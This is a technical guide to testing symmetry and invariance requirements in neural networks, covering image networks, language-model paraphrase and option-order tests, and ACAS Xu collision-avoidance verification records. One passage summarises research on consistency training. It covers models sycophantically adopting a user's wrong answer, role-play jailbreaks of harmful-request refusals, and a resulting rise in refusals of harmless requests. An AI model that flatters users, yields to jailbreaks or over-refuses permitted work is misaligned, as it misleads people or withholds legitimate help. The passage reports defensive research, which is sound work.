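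Adding all quarter-turns and mirror images makes the training set eight times as large but adds no computation once the network is in use. Averaging the network's outputs over the same eight transformations needs no extra training but takes eight runs per picture. Equivariant layers can save weights, data and computation, according to Shahverdi and colleagues, who add that their theorem doesn't show which approach works better in practice.

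A learned symmetry is approximate. The error may have little effect on average accuracy, as in the molecular networks of *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, but a safety requirement may apply to the worst-case error. Augmentation also doesn't guarantee the symmetry for inputs unlike the training data, whereas the proof that a convolutional layer is equivariant holds for every signal.

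Augmentation can make the average prediction of many networks exactly symmetric, but it doesn't guarantee this for a single ordinary network. Earlier work showed the result for infinitely large groups of networks trained from different random starting weights. Dong and colleagues extend it to Bayesian networks, which draw their weights at random from a learned distribution. If that distribution is symmetric at the start, training on all the transformed copies keeps it symmetric under mild conditions, and the average prediction is exactly equivariant. A real system can average only a limited number of draws, which introduces some error. Their bound on this error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many draws.

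The choice should depend on how certain the symmetry is. Renumbering the atoms of a molecule never changes its energy, so there is little reason to make a network learn that symmetry. In road scenes, a network with built-in mirror symmetry could not use clues that distinguish a scene from its mirror image, such as the lettering on signs. Developers who are unsure of a symmetry can have the network learn it, which allows exceptions, but they then need the statistical tests or region-wide proofs that building it in would have made unnecessary.

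### Tests for a network that is equivariant by design

A proof about the layers doesn't cover the rest of the system or the many requirements unrelated to the symmetry, so the following tests are still necessary.

| Test | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|
| Paired test of the finished network, with the preprocessing and hardware of the real system | A layer that breaks the symmetry, a coding mistake, or damage from compressing the network |
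| Shifts that are not multiples of the total stride, and angles between quarter-turns | Sensitivity to transformations that the design covers only approximately |
| Objects close to the edge of the picture | Effects of padding |
| Labelled examples in every condition | Answers that are consistent but wrong |
| Pairs of inputs that need different answers, such as 6 and 9 | A symmetry that the task does not have, or a design that cannot tell the inputs apart |

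Position codes are one possible cause of a failed paired test. Developers usually add these learned codes to the image patches in a vision transformer. Shahverdi and colleagues explain that the codes exist to break symmetries the task doesn't have, such as an arbitrary reordering of the patches. The codes can also break a symmetry that the network is required to have.

Once the paired test has confirmed that an exactly symmetric network gives the same answer at all four quarter-turns, testers should use new photographs, because more quarter-turned copies of the same photographs add no independent results. Each wrong answer also matters more, because a network that misses an object in one orientation will miss it in the other three.

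## Invariance requirements for language models

A language model receives a text, called a prompt, and writes a reply. Its developers may want the answer to stay the same when a user paraphrases a question, reorders the answer options, replaces one person's name with another or adds an opinion. These invariance requirements are like the ones for images, except that no formula turns a question into its paraphrases. Someone has to judge whether the new wording still asks the same thing, and the test is invalid if they misjudge it.

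### Exact and inexact transformations

| The answer shall not change when | Definition of the transformation | Cases to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| the options appear in another order | Exact: a program reorders the list | Options that refer to others, such as "all of the above" |
| one name replaces another | Exact, given a list of names | Questions whose answer depends on who the person is |
| the user states an opinion | Exact, given a fixed sentence to add | Questions about the user's own preferences |
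| the user paraphrases the question | A judgement that the meaning is the same | Wordings that change the meaning |

Even in the exact case, a test must compare the right part of the output. Suppose the right answer to a question is Canberra, which is option B. If the options are reordered so that Canberra becomes option C, a model that answered B should now answer C. Its chosen city is invariant to the reordering, but the letter is equivariant. A test that required the same letter both times would fail this model and pass one that always answers B.

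The tester therefore has to compare the inputs as well as the outputs. With reordered options and letter answers, a program can make both comparisons exactly. With paraphrases and letter answers, only the output comparison is exact, and with paraphrases and free-text answers, neither is. Errors in the inputs also limit how strict a requirement can be. If 5% of the paraphrases change the question's correct answer, a perfect model changes its answer in 5% of the tests and fails a requirement that allows only 2%.

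### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted metamorphic testing to text models in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a table with a row for each ability the model needs, such as vocabulary, negation or the recognition of names, and a column for each of three kinds of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples with known answers. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food", which a sentiment model should label negative.
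- An *invariance test* changes something irrelevant. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment.
- A *directional expectation test* specifies which way the output may move. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the sentiment more positive. The test allows a rise of 0.1 as a tolerance.

In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 15.1% of those that swapped people's names. It also failed 90.4% of the minimum functionality tests with sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Invariance tests could easily miss that fault, because a model that mishandles the negation may make the same wrong prediction whichever airline or city the sentence mentions. These failure rates are now only of historical interest, but testers still use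 the three kinds of test. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues (see the first section) searched 1,024 papers for metamorphic relations that apply to text. They found 191, covering 24 kinds of task, and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) and Hermes 2. Of 561,267 tests, 18% failed. The failure rate was lowest for GPT-4 (14%) and highest for Hermes 2 (21%).

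The failure rate ranged from 0 to 80% and depended far more on the relation tested than on the model. The relation with the 80% failure rate involved pairs such as a parent and a child. If the model is asked how the second person is related to the first, instead of how the first is related to the second, its answer should reverse.

Three of the researchers inspected more than 900 of the failures and judged 38% to be false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the team's testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was the transformation. For example, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", leaving a question few people could answer. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can legitimately raise a sentiment score. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because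 the similarity score failed to match "unknown" with an equivalent reply in different words.

Real faults often do not recur every time a test is repeated. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times, and 28% failed every time. Among the failures they had inspected, only 21% of the real faults failed all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation. A garbled question stays garbled on every run, so a failure that always recurs is a good reason to check the input first.

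### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning

Testers can reduce false alarms by filtering paraphrases before testing the model. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question. They dropped any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original, then had GPT-4.1-mini check whether the rest asked for exactly the same information. A second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

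*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses two judges to assess whether each paraphrase keeps the meaning and the constraints of the task, reads as natural English and really changes the wording. An objection from either judge excludes the paraphrase. The tested models' answers are not used in the selection, which matters because a tester who discards pairs after seeing models fail on them may discard evidence of real faults. *The Wording Effect* (2026) requires only that the correct answer stay the same, which also allows changes to the names in a maths problem.

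Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that paraphrasing usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result for the paraphrases. Accuracy changed little because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8 to 23% of their answers.

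Overall rates can hide such changes in other studies too. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested four models on 262 prompts and their paraphrases and found no reliable shift. However, it compared how often each model made a certain choice overall, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

### Option order in newer models

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the answer options of multiple-choice questions through every position. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model did not always choose the same option. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and ARC contains school science questions.

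| Model | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7 | 30.0 |

A model can be unstable without favouring any position. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, it found the right option almost equally often in every position (the standard deviation across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points), but its choice still varied on 53.3% of the MMLU questions. A tester who checked only for a preference for one position would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

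Larger and newer models do better. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, changed its answer on 0 to 2.4% of the items in three small test sets. These items were easy for the model, which got at least 96.6% of them right. The set on which it never changed its answer had only 58 items, so the true rate of change there could be as high as 5%.

High accuracy limits how many answers can change. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three sets of instructions. GPT-5 got 98.8% right with minimal instructions and 98.6% with detailed ones. Whenever its answer changed between the two, at least one of the answers was wrong, so at most 1.2% + 1.4% = 2.6% of its answers changed. Shuffling the options also had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Most of the models in these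 studies are small or more than a year old, so their failure rates may be higher than those of the strongest current models.

An apparent effect of the order of the options can also come from their wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the two effects for yes-or-no questions. For GPT-5.4 mini with little reasoning, the effect of the words was 0.181 and the effect of their position was 0.006 on the same scale.

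### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, two runs on the same prompt will differ in correctness with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A tester who ran each of two wordings once would therefore record an invariance failure 18% of the time even if the wording had no effect.

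The requirement therefore has to be about probabilities, for example that paraphrasing shall not change the probability of a correct answer by more than 0.05. Let p and q be this probability for two wordings of a question. One answer to each wording will differ in correctness with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these probabilities from the expression above leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the wording makes no difference. For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, answers differ with probability 0.50 between wordings and 0.34 on average within a wording, and the difference of 0.16 is (0.9 − 0.5)².

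*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with four models and three benchmarks. Each model answered every question in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers disagreed more between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark where it got about 1% right, which left little room for change. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the disagreement was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between runs of the same wording. By the formula above, the probability of a correct answer typically differed by about √(0.172 − 0.066) = 0.33 between two wordings of the same question.

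Tests still need a control when random word choice is turned off. When the models always picked the most probable word, 0.2 to 4.9% of repeated runs differed in correctness because of small variations in how the servers computed the probabilities. Correctness differed between wordings in up to 16.4% of cases.

Repeated runs can also test whether rewording a single question changes a model's answers. If the model answers "yes" in 19 of 20 runs on the original and 12 of 20 on a paraphrase, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Someone who tests 1,000 questions this way should expect up to 20 such gaps even if the wording never matters.

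Finding no significant difference doesn't establish invariance. Ku used an equivalence test, which a model passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than 2 percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed in all nine comparisons between instructions. The two smallest models had no significant differences overall but passed in none of the nine, because their results varied too much.

### Relations and tests written by models

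Language models can do much of the tester's work. Of the 93 studies in the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, 34 use a model to automate some part of metamorphic testing. Typically, the model proposes metamorphic relations based on a manual, requirements or source code, then writes the code that transforms the inputs. In the most automated systems, it also runs the tests and uses the failures to design new tests.

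According to the survey, an early trial with ChatGPT on nine programs produced some correct relations and many that were vague or wrong. A later method added self-checks, trial runs and expert feedback. For a program used in the safety design of thermal-hydraulic systems, it found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. Another tool takes a single pair of inputs from an existing test and writes a general transformation. It succeeded for over 72% of the incomplete relations on which it was tested.

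The survey warns that a model may have the same weaknesses as the model it tests, especially if both belong to the same family. Suppose a model tests itself and tends to overlook the word "only". It may drop the word from a paraphrase, approve the paraphrase as equivalent and then give both versions the same answer. The test would pass even though the two questions have different correct answers.

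The studies above run this risk. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write their more complex transformations and also tested it, along with two other models. *Same Question, Different Answers* used GPT-4.1-mini to write, judge and answer its paraphrases. Neither model had an obvious advantage. Hermes 2 failed most often of the three, and GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy on school maths problems fell by 5.3 points across the wordings, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4.1 and 4.4 to 6.3 for the Qwen models. This is only weak evidence against the risk, because the models differ in many other ways. It is safer to use different model families for writing, answering and judging, as the survey recommends, and to have people inspect some of the passed tests.

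### Training for consistency

A language model, like other trained networks, has no faulty line of code to correct after a failed test. Terragni mentions rewriting the prompt or filtering the output instead. Developers can also train the model to ignore the irrelevant change.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) tests two ways to train a language model to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt. Both use a clean prompt and a longer version with an addition such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The first method trains the model to respond to the longer prompt with the answer it gave to the clean one. The second trains the model's activations on the longer prompt to match those on the clean prompt, over the words that both prompts end with.

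Both methods made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, and the first did so without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. With the second, Gemma 2 2B resisted the wrong suggestion 64% of the time, up from 49%. These tests always suggested a wrong answer. A full invariance test should also suggest right ones, because a model that switches to the right answer only when the user proposes it is still following the user.

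The team also trained models to keep refusing harmful requests when the user wraps them in a role-play or other distracting text. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first method cut the success rate of these attacks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also more often refused harmless requests that looked harmful. The second method reduced the attacks' success rate less and caused fewer of these refusals.

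Consistency training spreads the model's behavior on the clean prompt, including its mistakes, to other versions of that prompt. To avoid teaching the models to be consistently unsafe, Irpan and colleagues used a harmful request only if the model had refused it in its plain form. Like training an image network on rotated pictures, the method lowers the failure rate but doesn't guarantee that the model will respond consistently to a new prompt.

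### What can be proved

Invariance to option order is the easiest of the four requirements to prove. Four options have only 24 possible orders, so if a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, running all 24 shows whether it is invariant on that question. The rotations that Hanna and Feng used cover four of those orders.

Developers can also guarantee that the order of the options never affects the model's answer. A program can sort the options alphabetically before the model receives them, then convert the chosen letter back to match the user's order. The model may still be biased toward option A, but it gets the same prompt whatever order the user chose. Hanna and Feng describe an earlier method, Set-Based Prompting, that changes how the model processes positions so that the order of the options can't affect the output. The method left accuracy essentially unchanged.

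Another way is to have the model score each option separately and choose the one with the highest score, but this prevents it from comparing options. In Hanna and Feng's tests, ties decided whether the answer was right on 4.9 to 21.2% of MMLU questions, and accuracy on questions with options like "all of the above" was 12 to 23 points lower than with ordinary prompts. These guarantees don't depend on the weights, so they hold for models of any size. If the model picks words at random, they apply to the probabilities of the answers rather than to each answer.

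The same approach works for names if a program can find every name and replace it with a neutral placeholder, and if the answer doesn't depend on who the person is. Opinions are harder to remove because users can express them in many ways.

Invariance under paraphrase can't be proved for any model, however small, because nobody can define the set of all paraphrases. A tester can choose a smaller, well-defined set, such as every combination of five approved synonyms for each of ten words, which gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, wordings. Running them all would be slow, and general verifiers can't yet check a large model without those runs. These verifiers struggle with vision transformers of fewer than 80,000 weights, and Gemma 4 is almost 400,000 times as large.

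## Recording the evidence for a safety assessment

A safety assessor usually reads records of tests and proofs instead of repeating them. For each requirement, the assessor needs to find the tests or proofs that checked it, the version of the network they were run on and the result. The assessor also needs to be able to trace each result back to its requirement. Engineers call this *traceability*. In 2026, MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, published a worked example for a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

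### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that uses lookup tables to generate its advice. According to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, the tables need about 2 GB of memory, while 45 small networks that approximate them need about 3 MB.

MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) lists the five inputs of each network:

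- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), up to 60,760 feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, from −π to π, with positive angles to the left
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the system's own aircraft, also from −π to π
- the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for the advisories Clear-of-Conflict, Weak Left, Weak Right, Strong Left and Strong Right. The system gives the advisory with the highest score. It selects from 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

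### From requirements to stored proofs

MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) sets three architectural requirements: one network for each of the 45 combinations, five inputs per network, and five outputs per network. Each requirement links to the line of code that implements it, and ordinary unit tests check the networks. For example, one test loads every network and counts its outputs.

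These tests would miss a mix-up between networks. Each filename contains two numbers, one for the time and one for the previous advisory. MathWorks says the time comes first, but in its example, 3_2 stands for Weak Right and 1 second, so the advisory comes first. An engineer who followed the description would read 3_2 as 5 seconds and Weak Left, and could load the wrong network, which would still have five inputs and five outputs.

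The performance requirements come from ten formal properties used in the verification competition VNN-COMP. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 requirements. The table summarises them with the results from MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026).

| Property | Situation and required advice | Verified | Violated | Unproven |
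|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the Clear-of-Conflict score is at least −1500 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| φ2 | Same situation: Clear-of-Conflict never has the lowest score | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never Clear-of-Conflict | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| φ4 | Slower intruder straight ahead and flying away: never Clear-of-Conflict | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: Strong Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
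| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: Clear-of-Conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after Weak Left: Clear-of-Conflict or Weak Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| φ9 | Intruder near, even after Weak Right: Strong Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ10 | Distant intruder after Strong Left: Clear-of-Conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 137 | 47 | 2 |

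MathWorks' verification function can prove only that the same output stays highest throughout a box of inputs. Other properties need extra layers that turn them into this form. For φ1, the extra layer has two outputs, zero and the Clear-of-Conflict score plus 1,500. If the second output is always higher, the score is always above −1,500. The program then uses branch and bound on the box of inputs, up to a maximum number of rounds.

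The unit tests for these 186 requirements check a file of stored verification results instead of running the networks on sample inputs. A pass therefore means that a verifier has proved the property for every input in the stated region.

However, a stored proof can be out of date. The results file identifies each network by its number, not by its weights. If a developer retrains a network without running the verifier again, the test will still pass because of the old proof. The example also supplies a prepared results file for anyone who has skipped the verification. Developers can prevent this by storing a checksum of the weights with each result and having the test compare it with the current network's checksum.

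### Implemented, verified, violated, unproven

MathWorks' software tracks two properties of every requirement. One is whether the requirement is *implemented*, meaning that the design incorporates it. MathWorks shows this for the architectural requirements by linking each one to a line of code. No line of code makes a network satisfy φ2, so MathWorks instead records the justification that the networks are deep and large enough to be capable of it. All 186 performance requirements therefore count as implemented, including the 47 that the networks violate, so an assessor should not treat "implemented" as evidence of how a network behaves.

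A requirement is *verified* if the program has found a proof, *violated* if it has found a counterexample, and *unproven* if it reached its limit without finding either. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* explains that an unproven property may be true or false.

Violated and unproven requirements both appear as failed tests, but they call for different responses. An unproven requirement needs more computing time or a stronger verifier. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) runs α,β-CROWN, the competition's winning verifier, on φ6 and gets the same result as before. Because α,β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks, it could in principle also settle the two unproven cases of φ2.

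The violated example in MathWorks' test report is φ2 for the network with previous advisory Clear-of-Conflict and 1 second until loss of vertical separation. The counterexample has an intruder 55,950 feet (17 km) away and slightly to the left, flying at 41 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,185. The scores are:

| Clear-of-Conflict | Weak Left | Weak Right | Strong Left | Strong Right |
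|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0180 | −0.7554 | −0.7284 | −1.0127 | −0.6766 |

Clear-of-Conflict has the lowest score, which violates φ2. The network would advise a strong right turn, although the aircraft would take at least 45 seconds to reach each other at these speeds.

MathWorks confirms the counterexample by running the network on it. This step is necessary because the search looks for an input whose result differs from the result at the centre of a box, so if the centre violates the property, the search may store an input that satisfies the property.

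A violation can also mean that the requirement is wrong. The three networks that violate φ3 are the ones for a previous advisory of Clear-of-Conflict and at least 60 seconds until loss of vertical separation. In φ3, the intruder is at most 1,800 feet ahead and the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. They therefore pass within a second, long before they could be at the same height, so Clear-of-Conflict seems to be good advice. MathWorks notes that the original study applied φ1 to φ4 to only some of the networks, whereas the competition applies them to all 45.

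The record should also include the source of each number in a requirement. For example, φ2 applies at distances of 55,947.691 feet or more. In the rescaled units of the competition's networks, this threshold is (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6. Someone probably chose it as a round number in those units, so an assessor should ask whether it matches any operational need.

### Catching the known errors

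If the requirement is right and the network is wrong, developers can retrain the network or catch its errors during operation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, for two simplified relatives of ACAS Xu. They treat the original lookup table as the complete specification, run the network on every entry and store the correct advice in a smaller table wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the program checks the smaller table before using the network. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the original entries, and with the stored corrections the system matches the whole table.

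This exhaustive testing proves agreement at every point of the table's grid, but real encounters usually fall between grid points. An earlier study of the same idea used verifiers to check 304,000 whole boxes of inputs, but only for fixed speeds and zero seconds until loss of vertical separation. A record of "100% correct" therefore has to state whether the claim covers only the grid points or also the inputs between them.

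### A mirror requirement, as an illustration

None of the ten properties is a symmetry. The following requirement is an invented illustration, not part of MathWorks' example. If an encounter is reflected left to right, the left and right advisories shall swap. The reflection changes the signs of θ and ψ and leaves the distance and speeds alone. It also turns a previous Weak Left into a previous Weak Right, so the requirement has to compare two networks:

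F_right(ρ, −θ, −ψ, v_own, v_int) = swap(F_left(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int))

F_left is the network for previous advisory Weak Left, and F_right is the network for Weak Right at the same time value. "Swap" exchanges the two weak scores with each other and the two strong scores with each other. The networks for the two strong advisories form a second pair, and the network for Clear-of-Conflict is paired with itself. Three comparisons at each of nine time values give 27 requirements.

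The φ2 counterexample can be used for a mirror test. The same network handles the mirrored encounter, so the tester changes θ from 0.1186 to −0.1186 and ψ from −1.413 to 1.413 and runs it again. The scores should be −1.0180, −0.7284, −0.7554, −0.6766 and −1.0127, and the advisory should be Strong Left. A network that returned these scores would pass the mirror test but still violate φ2 in both encounters.

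Developers trained the networks without enforcing this symmetry, so the requirement needs a tolerance. If every score may differ by up to 0.02, the advisory is certain to swap whenever the highest score leads by more than 0.04. In this encounter, Strong Right leads Weak Right by 0.0518, so a network that meets the tolerance will swap the advisory.

Before testing the networks, an engineer should check whether the lookup table has the symmetry. Head-on encounters are a likely exception. If the intruder is straight ahead and flying directly towards the aircraft, ψ can be written as π or −π, and the reflection swaps these values without changing the encounter. The mirror requirement then calls for opposite advice in the same situation unless the left and right scores are equal. Under the rules of the air, both aircraft turn right in such cases, so the requirement should exclude them.

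A paired test would draw random encounters from realistic simulations and add cases near θ = 0 and θ = ±π. The networks are small enough to run on 300,000 encounters for each of the 27 requirements. If none of the random encounters fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.001% at 95% confidence.

A proof would work like the two-copy proofs in the previous sections, but with two different networks of 300 ReLUs each. The joint network has only five inputs, so splitting the region into small boxes is practical, but the proof may still not finish. SABRE solved fewer than half of its two-run problems for collision avoidance.

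An easier proof could cover part of the requirement. The mirror image of φ5 requires Strong Left when an intruder is near and approaching from the right. This property concerns a single run, so MathWorks' existing function can check it once someone changes the signs of the angles. Developers could also build the symmetry in by deleting the 18 networks for previous right turns. For those cases, the program would reflect the encounter, run the corresponding left network and swap the scores back. For a previous Clear-of-Conflict, it would reflect every encounter with an intruder on the right. This would leave 27 networks and remove the need for a two-network proof, but the program would still need a rule for intruders exactly ahead or behind.

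### ForMuLA

In the ForMuLA trial, EASA and Collins Aerospace used formal methods to check the stability, robustness and monotonicity of a bearing-life estimator. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains the first two. *Stability* means that a small disturbance of the input doesn't cause a large change in the output, while *robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. The team used statistical methods to assess data quality, which no proof about the network can establish.

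Neither EASA's summary nor Cofer's slides gives the number of properties that held, so they support the choice of method more than any claim about this estimator. MathWorks' counts of 137, 47 and 2 are more useful to an assessor.

### What assessors ask for

For cars, ISO 26262 remains the general standard, and the newer ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals with AI. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering safety over the entire life cycle of AI development and deployment. The SAE report itself offers verification methods but no mandatory requirements. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", so an invariance requirement counts as a stability requirement.

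In aviation, the most detailed guidance is EASA's March 2024 concept paper. The table lists the objectives that matter most for testing invariance, with examples of suitable evidence.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence for an invariance requirement |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements and show that test cases cover all of them | Paired tests, each linked to the requirement |
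| LM-12 | Verify stability under disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain | Tests over the full range of the transformation, including its ends |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions, including unfamiliar and adversarial inputs | Tests in snow and fog, and a search for the most harmful transformation |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test data cover the whole domain completely and representatively | The number of seeds in each condition |
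| LM-16 | Confirm that verification is complete and justify discrepancies | An explanation of every failed or unproven case |
| IMP-06 | Show that converting or optimising the model has not damaged its properties | A repeated proof or test on the converted network |
| IMP-11 | Repeat requirements-based verification with the model on its target hardware | Paired tests on the aircraft's computer |

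LM-16 also calls for performance results that cover all pairs of parameters of the operational design domain, the same pairwise coverage used to choose test cases, and for stability results that cover the whole domain. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA suggests checking stability coverage by dividing the domain into boxes. Under LM-16, each of the 49 failed tests in the ACAS Xu example would need a justification.

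Aviation engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement, but Cofer points out that a neural network's individual weights and neurons don't represent design choices that anyone could trace. Engineers can still trace everything around the network, including its data. EASA expects an unambiguous link from every dataset back to its source, with each processing step reproducible. For a rotation test, this means recording the original photograph, the angle and the version of the program that rotated it.

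EASA can apply its concept paper to individual certification projects, but the paper is not yet a binding rule. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the separate areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

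The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. An applicant who cites the standard should give the draft number, since the objectives may still change.

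The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It will also exclude the most critical functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and the first issue will go no higher than level C. Christensen and colleagues warn that wrong advice from a system in the ACAS X family could lead to catastrophic emergencies, so the networks in MathWorks' example would probably fall outside the first issue's scope.

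Assessors may also question the tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but needs it if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. This reasoning also applies to verifiers, so the record should include the name of any second verifier that reached the same result, as for φ6.

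### One page per requirement

The evidence for a requirement should fit on one page, with references to the full results. The first record below uses MathWorks' published result, and the second uses invented results for one of the 27 mirror requirements.

| | φ2 for one network | Mirror requirement for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, and the own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more, Clear-of-Conflict shall not have the lowest score | Reflecting an encounter and using the paired network shall swap the left and right scores, except in head-on encounters |
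| Version | Network 1_2; no checksum stored | Networks 2_3 and 3_3, with checksums; verifier version and random seed |
| Cases | Every input in the stated region | 300,000 random simulated encounters, and an attempted proof for the whole region |
| Tolerance | None | 0.02 in each score |
| Result | One counterexample, confirmed by running the network | No failures, so a failure rate of at most 0.001% with 95% confidence |
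| Proof status | Violated | Proved for 90% of the region, unproven for the rest |
| Remaining gap | Engineers have to retrain the network, catch the error in operation or justify a change to the requirement | Failures may exist in the unproven 10%; nobody has tested the networks on the aircraft's computer |
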